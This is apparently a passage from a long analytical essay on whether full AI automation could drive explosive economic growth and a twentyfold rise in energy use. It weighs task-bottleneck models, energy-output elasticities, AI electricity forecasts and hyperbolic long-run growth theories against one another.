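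Base growth includes people getting better at their tasks, and the machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For private businesses since 1950, base growth was about −0.1% a year, capital's share was 35% and the machines' lead was 3.6 percentage points. Together, these figures roughly account for actual productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

The base growth figure is so low because automation also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which lets them get more done in each. If σ is 0.3, giving up 1.7% of their tasks each year would raise workers' effective productivity by about 2.4% a year. That would account for all of the actual 2.3% rise, leaving none to attribute to people improving.

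Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth. This supports the weak-link argument, since better machines would have added little to productivity if people had kept doing the same tasks.

The exact numbers are much less certain. The economists call the use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead might have been as small as 0.1 percentage points. The estimate of lost growth is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

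### The slow path and the fast path

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti projected future growth with a model in which research becomes more productive as machines take over its tasks. They found that growth would speed up, but very slowly. Output per person would be 4% higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060.

The revised March version of the model lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and adds a fast case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Jones presented newer figures in a talk in May and called the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rapid long-run improvement in computer chips.

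| Version | Slow case: extra output per person in 2040 | Slow case: extra output per person in 2060 | Fast case: growth rate in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 paper | 4% | 19% | none |
| March 2026 paper | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 talk | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow case changed little when σ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, partly because the economists refitted the rest of the model to the same historical record. How fast machines improve matters much more. In the March version, both cases use a σ of 0.3, but machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the slow case and 9.5 points faster in the fast case. That difference raises growth in 2040 from a little over 2% to nearly 10%.

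Two other assumptions hold growth back. One is that people get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose mostly by judgement. The other is that the economy invests 20% of its output however profitable machines become, though people would probably invest more if returns soared.

The model allows for full automation. Jones and Tonetti consider three endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep about 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If machines do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls back to roughly the rate at which people improve. But in the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so full automation doesn't arrive until the next century. The slow case is therefore a forecast of late automation, not of slow growth once automation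 is complete.

In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. No real economy could reach infinite income, but growth in the fast case would matter for energy use long before then. The figures from Jones's talk imply that income per person would rise about 23-fold between 2030 and 2050. If energy use kept its past relation to output, it would rise roughly ninefold, which is less than twentyfold but far more than expected under business as usual. The fast case starts around 2020 with growth already above 4%, which the US economy has not sustained, so its dates are probably several years too early.

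### Acemoglu's estimate

Before these projections, the best-known forecast of slow growth came from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the following decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Two other economists, Aghion and Bunel, questioned some of the data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the two estimates amount to about 1% and about 7% of extra output.

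Binder complains that a widely cited estimate of about 1%, evidently Acemoglu's, essentially holds AI at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. By August 2026, Binder could point out that AI had begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's estimate may still be a reasonable guess at what the chatbots of 2023 would have added, but it shouldn't count as evidence about the effects of full automation, which it did not cover.

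### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that workers whose tasks machines take over can do the remaining tasks. If people must still handle one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Binder thinks someone will probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then.

This matches the 20-fold figure for an elasticity of zero in the first table. Binder thus accepts the most pessimistic view of how well tasks can replace one another, but assumes every worker can change jobs. If only half of the displaced workers could do the remaining tasks, the limit would be about tenfold. Retraining could be a serious obstacle, because an economy growing at the rates Binder expects could reach that limit within a decade, and an accountant needs time to become an electrician.

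Binder's figure also depends on "one task in twenty" meaning a twentieth of the tasks people do today, rather than a twentieth of all tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of all tasks and people do 19%. If people kept 5% of all tasks, each of those tasks would have 3.8 times as many workers as now. Output could then rise only 3.8-fold if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, it could rise almost sevenfold, still well short of twentyfold.

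Binder accepts that cost disease is real but argues that it would not stop industry from expanding. This is a strong reply for energy use, because physical production could rise enormously even while care and teaching, which might come to dominate consumer spending, held down GWP growth. Of the five examples of lasting human work that Jones and Tonetti give, only electrical work clearly belongs to the industries that an expanding machine economy would need. But even one such task could be a serious bottleneck. If robots couldn't wire a building, the shortage of electricians would slow the construction of every new factory, and the high self-reproduction rates from input-output tables would no longer apply.

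### How Epoch's model gets faster growth

*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, includes bottlenecks between tasks and still produces very fast growth. It links spending on computing to the tasks that AI can perform, and links those tasks to output, part of which pays for more computing. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70% of them.

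Potlogea and Ho don't take the model's dates literally. With its standard settings, the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion. So they tried three more pessimistic assumptions: AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks. Growth in the model still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

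Growth of 12% a year would be extraordinary, but energy use would have to grow 16% a year to rise twentyfold in two decades. The result also depends partly on the chosen elasticity, which is about 0.6 in the standard settings. If 40% of tasks became free over five years and no workers moved, an elasticity of 0.6 would raise the combined output of all tasks 2.2-fold, or about 17% a year. At 0.3, output would rise by only a quarter, or 4.5% a year. Potlogea and Ho say that much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent fast growth in their model, but much of that growth comes from the speed of automation. Spread over forty years instead of five, even the 2.2-fold rise would add only about 2% a year.

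Critics object that the model has only one consumer good. Tasks in it can hold one another back during production, but people in it can't run short of care while they have more manufactured goods than they want. The model therefore rules out the cost disease Baumol described. This is a serious problem for Potlogea and Ho's claim that such effects are "overrated", since their model can test only the kind that arises in production. Defenders reply that fast growth doesn't require equal progress on every product, as long as the slowest important ones improve quickly enough. That's true, but someone still has to show that those products would improve that quickly.

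GATE also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and that it can replace manual workers without robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the second assumption produces some unrealistic predictions. Even after Potlogea and Ho allow for investors' doubts and developers' limited share of the benefits, the model's recommended spending on AI is around 15% of gross world product, many times what the world was spending. They conclude that very confident forecasts in either direction are probably wrong. That seems right to me as a reading of the model, and its growth rates shouldn't carry much weight by themselves.

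### Disagreements about AI and disagreements about economics

Much of this dispute is about what machines will be able to do, and when. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case. The blogger attributes nearly all of the gap to different assumptions about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this by about 2030, while the slow case implies the 2040s or later. Once robots can do such work, the blogger argues, shortages of things like energy would limit growth, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter.

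There is little evidence for 2030. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at long computer-based tasks and asserts without evidence that the trend will extend to physical work. But the historical data are also a weak guide, because Jones and Tonetti's statistics end between 2017 and 2023 and contain almost nothing about the effects of recent AI.

Some objections that sound economic are also really about capability. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises the idea of adding "digital workers" to Jones and Tonetti's model, whose numbers can grow as fast as people invest in them. The model already lets machines fully replace people in any task the machines do well enough. Digital workers would therefore change the results only if they could do tasks that the model currently reserves for people, or could take over those tasks sooner.

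Even if economists agreed on what AI could do, they would still disagree about how easily tasks can replace one another, how quickly workers can change jobs and how much more people would invest as returns rose. Coey also points out that in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would concentrate their research on it.

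That would probably make bottlenecks end sooner than the slow path implies, but large rewards don't guarantee quick results. Companies have long had strong reasons to automate driving, and Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars completed a US government-sponsored desert race in 2005.

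## The case that output could grow without energy keeping pace

Even if no bottleneck held output back, energy use might grow much more slowly than the economy. A family that becomes ten times richer spends much of the extra money on better goods and on services, which often take little energy to provide, rather than on heating ten times as many rooms or driving ten cars. If the world economy grew this way, full automation could bring explosive growth without raising energy use twentyfold.

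### Energy intensity and elasticity

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output. It falls whenever output grows faster than energy use, which economists call decoupling. Decoupling is relative if energy use still rises, and absolute if energy use stays flat or falls while output grows.

The energy elasticity of output is the percentage rise in energy use that goes with a 1% rise in output. With an elasticity of 0.7, for example, 10% more output goes with about 7% more energy. If the elasticity ε stays constant, energy use rises twentyfold when output has multiplied by

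20^(1/ε)

Small differences in the elasticity therefore matter enormously over a large rise.

| Elasticity | Rise in output that goes with 20 times the energy | Output growth a year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20-fold | 16% |
| 0.7 | 72-fold | 24% |
| 0.5 | 400-fold | 35% |
| 0.4 | 1,800-fold | 45% |
| 0.3 | 22,000-fold | 65% |

### What past growth suggests

The best-known estimate of the income elasticity of energy use is about 0.7. Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, compared income and energy use per person in 99 countries. The elasticity hardly changed between 1971, when it was 0.69, and 2010, when it was 0.72. Energy intensity tended to fall in countries that were getting richer but not in the others, so time alone doesn't seem to make economies more efficient. Liddle and Huntington, in *Revisiting the Income Elasticity of Energy Consumption*,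 also found values of around 0.7, using data from 78 countries up to 2016.

Those comparisons give every country equal weight. For the 99 countries combined, output per person doubled between 1971 and 2010 while energy use per person rose by a third, which implies an elasticity of 0.4. The figure is lower because energy use grew slowly in the rich countries, which used most of the energy in 1971.

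The Energy Institute's totals for the past 75 years imply an elasticity of nearly 0.7, but they include population growth. Twice as many people living in the same way would use twice the energy and produce twice the output, which pulls the elasticity towards 1. World population won't grow much in the next twenty years, so 0.4 may be a better guide to how energy use grows as the same people get richer.

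Some newer estimates for rich countries are lower still. *Common Trends and Country Specific Heterogeneities in Long-Run World Energy Consumption* (Chang, Choi and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical elasticity at 0.2 to 0.3 in a group made up mostly of rich countries, and finds that it has been falling. AlKathiri, Darandary and Mikayilov (2025) studied 111 countries over three decades and found that the elasticity eventually reaches zero as countries develop. If the whole world came to behave like today's rich countries, with an elasticity of 0.3, output would have to grow about 22,000-fold for energy use to rise twentyfold, which is not realistic.

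In *Energy, Efficiency Gains and Economic Development*, the International Monetary Fund economists Bogmans, Kiyasseh and colleagues (2020) explain why estimates of the income elasticity of energy demand (the percentage change in energy use when income rises by 1 percent) differ so much. Using data from 127 countries, some of it going back to 1850, they find that the elasticity is low in poor countries, peaks at about 1 when income reaches $10,000 a person, and falls to zero at about $107,000. This is probably because families buy their first cars and appliances at middle incomes and eventually have all they want.

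World income was about $15,000 a person in 2015. If the whole world moved along this curve as a single country, energy use per person would peak at a little over three times its 2015 level. This is the strongest statistical argument against a twentyfold rise, but the income at which energy use peaks is uncertain because few countries have ever been rich enough to show it. The economists' range is $81,000 to $162,000 a person.

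Energy use has already levelled off in many rich countries, at incomes much lower than explosive growth would bring. Bogmans and colleagues attribute this to efficiency gains of about 1.2% a year. At ordinary growth rates, those gains offset the effect of rising income once it reaches about $43,000 a person. They would matter far less in explosive growth, because over twenty years they would leave energy use only about a fifth lower than it would otherwise be.

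High prices may also have caused much of the decoupling. In *What Is the Temporal Path of the GDP Elasticity of Energy Consumption*, Liddle (2023) finds that the elasticity in rich countries dropped abruptly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and argues that this counts against explanations based on a gradual shift to less material economies. If robots made solar panels very cheap, people would have less reason to save energy.

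### How much electricity AI uses

AI still uses little of the world's energy. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That is between 0.3% and 0.7% of the world's primary energy, depending on whether the electricity comes from solar panels or from burning fuel. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. To raise world energy use twentyfold by themselves, data centres would need roughly 6,500 times as much electricity as they used in 2025.

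The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a short text, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple answer. As people took up these uses, energy consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

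AI hardware does about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the power required to train the most advanced models has been doubling annually. Together, these rates imply that the computing power used to train these models grows almost threefold a year. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that US data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by then if the trend continues. Running constantly, they would use nearly 900 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA's forecast is lower partly because it expects shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment to slow construction.

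In *AI Electricity use* (2026), the economist John Quiggin gets a much smaller figure from OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on answering queries in 2025. If a quarter of this paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the company used 20 terawatt-hours, about 0.5% of US demand. Quiggin doubles that to 1% to cover the rest of the US industry, and expects about 2% by 2030.

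Ostrovsky puts AI's present share at "a few percent". Part of the gap probably comes from training and research, which Quiggin's calculation leaves out. The assumption that electricity makes up a quarter of the cost is also a guess.

Quiggin calculates that AI companies' stock market values would make sense only if AI came to use half as much electricity as the US uses now, and dismisses this as impossible because customers wouldn't pay for it. That judgement relies heavily on Quiggin's own habits and those of acquaintances, and it fits poorly with Ostrovsky's report that revenue at the fastest-growing leading AI company has been growing about tenfold a year. But even that much electricity would add only about 1% to world energy use.

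AI might be able to do all the world's work without using much more energy. At the central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, 1.3 million servers could replace the US workforce. If each draws 15 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need about 20 gigawatts. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 400 gigawatts, or 2% of present energy use. The top of the plausible range is a hundred times higher, and would require twice as much energy as the world now uses. Unless the true figure is near the top, most of a twentyfold rise would have to come from what AI builds and moves rather than from computing.

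AI can also raise energy use by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this growth would add 1–4% to world energy demand in 2035, because it expects the growth mainly in knowledge-based services and in rich countries. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that reaches final users, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. These forecasts are useful for AI that makes office workers more productive, but they don't cover robots that build factories.

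### When demand for computing outruns efficiency

Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) have tried to work out how the race between efficiency and demand might end. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, add AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy supply, energy demand, land use and emissions. They calculate AI's electricity use in the United States as

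E = S × γ

where S is the amount of computing and γ is the energy that each computation takes, including cooling. The demand for computing depends on its price and on people's incomes.

In the baseline scenario, γ never improves. AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, when they account for about a tenth of US electricity. In the "Slow" scenario, chips improve by roughly 180% a decade, which moderately reduces electricity use. In the "Rapid" scenario, performance doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035. Electricity use is then so low that the researchers consider the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

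Prices make little difference to electricity use, which changes by no more than 5% across the range that Kim and colleagues tried. Income matters far more. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for computing by 2.5%. If it raises demand by 3.5% instead, AI uses about 150% more electricity by mid-century.

Energy use rises when computing grows faster than efficiency. This happens at moderate income elasticities in the Slow scenario, but in the Rapid scenario it happens only if the elasticity is very high or after the efficiency gains run out. How long the gains last can shift the turning point by decades.

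The baseline is less pessimistic than it seems. Since γ is fixed, electricity use can double between 2030 and 2050 only if computing also doubles, and computing is now growing far faster than that. GCAM also takes economic growth as an input, so AI can't speed up growth in the model. If the economy grew by 16% a year, an income elasticity of 2.5 would make demand for computing grow by about 45% a year. Demand would then outpace efficiency from the start, since efficiency improves by only 34% a year in the Rapid scenario.

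### Growth that builds machines

The main objection to expecting low elasticities of energy use to GDP is that they were measured in economies where people eventually have enough cars and heating. *Understanding the energy-GDP elasticity* (Burke and Csereklyei, 2016) used data from 132 countries and found that household energy use rises very little with GDP, at least when firewood is included. An automated economy that reinvested its output would have no such limit on demand, because it could always use more factories.

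If the economy grew by building copies of its mines, factories and power stations, each doubling of output would also double energy use. Adding robots would then affect energy use more like adding people than like raising incomes. The elasticity of energy use with respect to output would be 1, as it is in Binder's input-output model once the economy settles into its fastest-growing mix of industries. It could be above 1 during the shift to that mix, because construction and machinery would replace services that use less energy.

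Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *New Perspectives on Growth and Sustainability. Glimpses into the AI Industrial Revolution*, calculate that output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from $0.21 to $0.11 early in the Industrial Revolution. Factory owners adopted steam engines because the engines were profitable, even though they wasted most of their coal. If AI reduced output per kilowatt-hour by the same proportion, energy use would rise twentyfold by the time output had grown only about tenfold.

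But one country's experience with early steam engines is weak evidence about AI. In northern and central Italy, which industrialised later, the ratio was steady over the period Contucci and colleagues studied. Modern engineers also know far more about saving energy than the first users of steam did.

Recent shifts in manufacturing have had small effects on energy demand. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that between 1990 and 2017 the decline of manufacturing reduced US energy demand by 4.1%, while its expansion raised China's by 10.7%. This suggests that moving from services to industry would not by itself multiply energy use. But the shift Binder describes would be much larger, with machinery alone rising from 1% of output to 17%. Even so, continued doubling of such an economy would raise energy use more than the shift itself.

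Better technology could offset some of this, but heavy industry has less room to improve than computing. Smelters use about 13 to 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a kilogram of aluminium, and the chemistry requires at least 6. The best plants that make steel from ore are also within about a factor of two of the physical minimum. Halving the energy used per tonne would offset only one doubling of production, or two years of growth in an economy that doubled every two years.

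Recycling metal takes much less energy than smelting ore, but it can't supply most of the metal for an economy growing this fast. If production grows twentyfold in twenty years and equipment lasts twenty years, the equipment wearing out by then will contain only a twentieth of the metal factories need.

Machine builders could still save energy by using less metal, designing lighter products or replacing furnaces and engines with electric equipment. These savings could be large, but to prevent a twentyfold rise in energy use they would have to keep pace with repeated doublings of production.

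### When efficiency raises energy use

Greater efficiency can even increase total energy use. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. Economists call it the Jevons effect when the extra use outweighs the saving on each use.

For AI, the direct version of this effect looks weak. Suppose electricity is a quarter of the cost of computing, as Quiggin assumes, and new chips need half as much electricity to do the same work. Computing becomes an eighth cheaper. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by 0.7%, the central figure in the KAIST study, people use about 10% more computing, and total electricity use still falls by 45%.

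In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet likewise argue that the Jevons effect does not explain AI's rising energy consumption. They think demand is growing because a new technology is spreading, and would grow even without efficiency gains. They also note that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew more slowly, and hardly grew from 2010 to 2018 as operators concentrated on efficiency. The spread of AI is harder to separate from its efficiency gains, however, since developers have often used those gains to train bigger and more capable models, which then attracted more users.

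The effect could be much stronger in an economy that builds more of itself, because saving energy frees machines to make other machines. The two-good economy of energy and machines described earlier grows at a rate of 0.81 a year. If its machine factories needed half as much energy, some power station equipment could move to the factories. Energy use would fall by 30% at first, but the growth rate would rise to 1.15. After about a year, the economy would be using more energy than it would have without the efficiency gain.

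This result depends on reinvesting everything. If people instead spent the savings on care or entertainment, energy use could stay lower. Koomey and Masanet think no one can know in advance whether AI's long-run, economy-wide effects will raise or lower energy use. That is reasonable for AI that helps people run today's economy, but a rise seems much more likely in an economy that reinvests most of its output in machines.

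### When GWP and physical production part company

Energy elasticities also depend on prices, because products that have become very cheap count for little in GWP.

In the earlier example, people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If factories use 20 times as much energy to make 20 times as many goods, while the amount of care stays the same, goods fall from 50% of spending to about 5%. If statisticians keep updating the prices they use, GWP rises only 1.9-fold, so the measured elasticity of energy use with respect to GWP is above 4.

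Heavy reinvestment would narrow this gap because firms would buy most of the new machines, which would support the machines' prices, and GWP includes investment. But the example shows why the outputs in the first table aren't minimum requirements. They are based on the assumption that the past relation between energy and measured output continues, and full automation could change prices more than anything in the historical data.

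Prices can also make measured output grow faster than energy use. If AI did ten times as many tasks with the same electricity, and statisticians counted each task as equally valuable, the measured output of AI services would rise tenfold without any extra energy. How much of that rise appeared in GWP would depend on what people paid for the tasks and how soon statisticians included them. US statisticians added mobile phones to the consumer price index only in 1998, about fifteen years after the phones first went on sale.

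## What the long history of growth suggests

Most of the evidence so far comes from models of hypothetical economies. Before considering any argument about AI, one can also make a starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior, from history. This estimate is based on how often growth has sped up enough to raise output or energy use twentyfold in two decades.

People read the record of long-run growth in at least three ways, so it doesn't give a single prior. In the most technologically advanced countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the term "standard story" for the forecast that growth will continue at roughly this rate.

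Over 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. By the estimates Davidson uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If the time between these tenfold rises keeps shrinking, growth would reach 30% a year within decades.

On a third reading, growth was close to zero until the Industrial Revolution, jumped once and then settled down. This reading gives no particular reason to expect another jump, but it doesn't rule one out.

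Everyone agrees that growth sped up at some point, and we can show this without ancient statistics. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links) points out in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* that average US income is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. At 2% a year, income rises 100-fold in about 230 years. If growth had always been that fast, Americans would have been on the edge of starvation in the 1790s, and nobody could have survived before then.

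### How hyperbolic growth works

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, it doubles faster as it gets bigger:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Here Y is output, dY/dt is how much output rises in a year, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of a × Y^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is 1, an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate.

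Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The next takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so output reaches infinity on a definite date. The same thing happens for any b above zero. The number of years left is

1 / (b × g)

where g is the current growth rate.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that such a curve matched 2,000 years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. The curve stopped working within about a decade of its publication, as population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

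### Roodman's forecast

Roodman fitted a more sophisticated version to gross world product in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $74 trillion in 2019. The model includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague in one century can delay growth in the next.

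Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55. At that value, the growth rate rises by 46% each time the economy doubles, and output has to rise about 66-fold for growth to become ten times faster. In his projections from 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Output can't be infinite. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either take off or collapse. When he extended a similar model to include natural resources that production depletes, output crashed instead of exploding.

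The forecast isn't very sensitive to overall errors in the ancient data. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to more recent ones, moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. But this test moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show what would happen if the estimate for just one period, such as the first century, were badly wrong.

A bigger problem is that the curve fits modern growth poorly. Roodman's companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), tests each observation against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

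This recent error matters because the forecast date of 2047 depends on a growth rate that the world hadn't reached. If b is 0.55 and output reaches infinity 28 years after 2019, the formula above implies that the economy should have been growing by 6–7% a year in 2019. In Roodman's data, growth had averaged about 3.7% a year since 2000.

The table shows how long GWP would take to rise twentyfold from different starting points, ignoring random shocks.

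| Path of growth | Growth at the start | Years to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3% | about 100 |
| Hyperbolic, from roughly the actual growth rate | 3% | about 50 |
| Hyperbolic, from the rate the 2047 date implies | 6.7% | about 23 |
| Hyperbolic, fast enough for twenty years | 7.6% | 20 |

Even someone who thinks growth is naturally hyperbolic should not expect the trend alone to raise energy use twentyfold within twenty years. If energy use followed the same kind of curve from its recent growth rate of 1.4%, a twentyfold rise would take about 105 years.

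AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives another reason to distrust the dates. Its estimate of b is similar, at 0.5 to 0.75. But data from the years 500 to 1000 put infinite output at around 2100, while data from 1300 to 1950 put it in the late twentieth century, which passed without any explosion in growth. Hyperbolic curves may describe the broad shape of past growth, but they predict dates poorly.

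### Whether growth climbed or jumped

The case for smooth acceleration also depends on how reliable the early data are. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that a well-known set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE apparently comes from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

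A detailed reply under the essay accepts much of this. Growth seems to have been faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the previous 10,000 years, but a 50% error in the population estimate for year 1 could explain the difference. The reply argues that this removes only one piece of evidence. Growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are much better, and a model with a few sudden jumps fits that period badly despite having more adjustable numbers.

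That seems a reasonable defence of gradual acceleration between 1500 and the twentieth century. It doesn't show that the acceleration was part of a pattern that began in the Stone Age, since a one-off transition lasting several centuries would produce similar data.

Evidence from isolated societies gives the hyperbolic view some independent support. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had little contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, according to Davidson, their order by level of technology exactly matched their order by initial population. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. But population may not have been the cause, because Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

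*A note on historical economic growth* points out that even if growth came in jumps, there could be another one. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models history as a series of periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, although the model allows for a long, slow transition before growth becomes that fast.

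If the next period sped up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every one to three weeks, and a twentyfold rise would take a few months at most. A later version of the paper shortened the doubling time to days, though Hanson describes the evidence as only weakly suggestive. He thinks such a change could come within a century.

This forecast rests on two or three past transitions, one of which was the growth of animal brains. It also depends on the form of the model. In another version, which simply adds the periods together, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also implies that world growth should eventually approach 12% a year, but there has been no sign of this since the paper appeared. Hanson's work is a good reason not to treat 3% as a natural limit, but it gives little guidance on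 how fast the economy would grow in the next period.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

Whether the old pattern could return depends on what caused it. One prominent explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas let people produce more food, more food supported a bigger population, and a bigger population came up with more ideas. However, Davidson notes that most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

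Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first. In a simple example from Roodman, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it invests enough to double each of them. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output to two units, and doubling technology doubles it again to four.

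The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from two to six. Output rises from 4 to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

From about 1880, however, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output still paid for better education and equipment, but it no longer produced more people. Davidson argues that this broke the loop, which would explain why growth stopped speeding up soon afterwards.

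A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. In the standard formula from earlier, capital has an exponent of 0.3 and labour 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for research adds 0.32, because a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth can feed on itself and accelerate only if the exponents of the inputs that output can buy add up to more than 1.

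| What output can buy | Sum of exponents | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and research | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | No |
| Capital, research and workers | 0.3 + 0.32 + 0.7 = 1.32 | Yes |

In the first case, growth depends on how fast the population grows. With these numbers, if the workforce grew by 1% a year, output would grow by about 1.8% a year in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu think this kind of theory fits history fairly well. It explains why growth accelerated when population depended on food, why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, and why long-run growth has never been much faster than population growth.

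A rival explanation is that ideas became harder to find. Davidson considered this but concluded that growth would probably have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is the ultimate cause of the steady growth in modern incomes. If he is right, incomes should grow more slowly over this century as population growth slows, unless something replaces the researchers that faster population growth would have supplied.

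It is hard to explain why growth should stay steady forever. Most theories have the problem described earlier: growth stays steady only if one number has an exact value. Davidson discusses one exception, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms constantly dilute research spending, which holds growth back. But this model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Growth may therefore be less certain to stay steady than its record since 1900 suggests.

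### What AI workers would change

If AI could replace human workers, the economy could again turn output into more labour, which would move it from the first row of the table to the second. Davidson argues that we should then, by default, expect growth to speed up, as it did before 1880.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reviews economic models and reaches a similar conclusion. In almost all of the models, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do the research. The effects of automating only research are less certain, because some parts of research might remain slow no matter how many AI researchers there were.

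Their results allow for scarce land and natural resources. If these receive 5% of income and the rest goes to capital, which now includes AI workers, automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold. Under the earlier formula for gradual automation, g / (1 − α), with α = 0.95, technology that improved by 1% a year would eventually bring growth of 20% a year.

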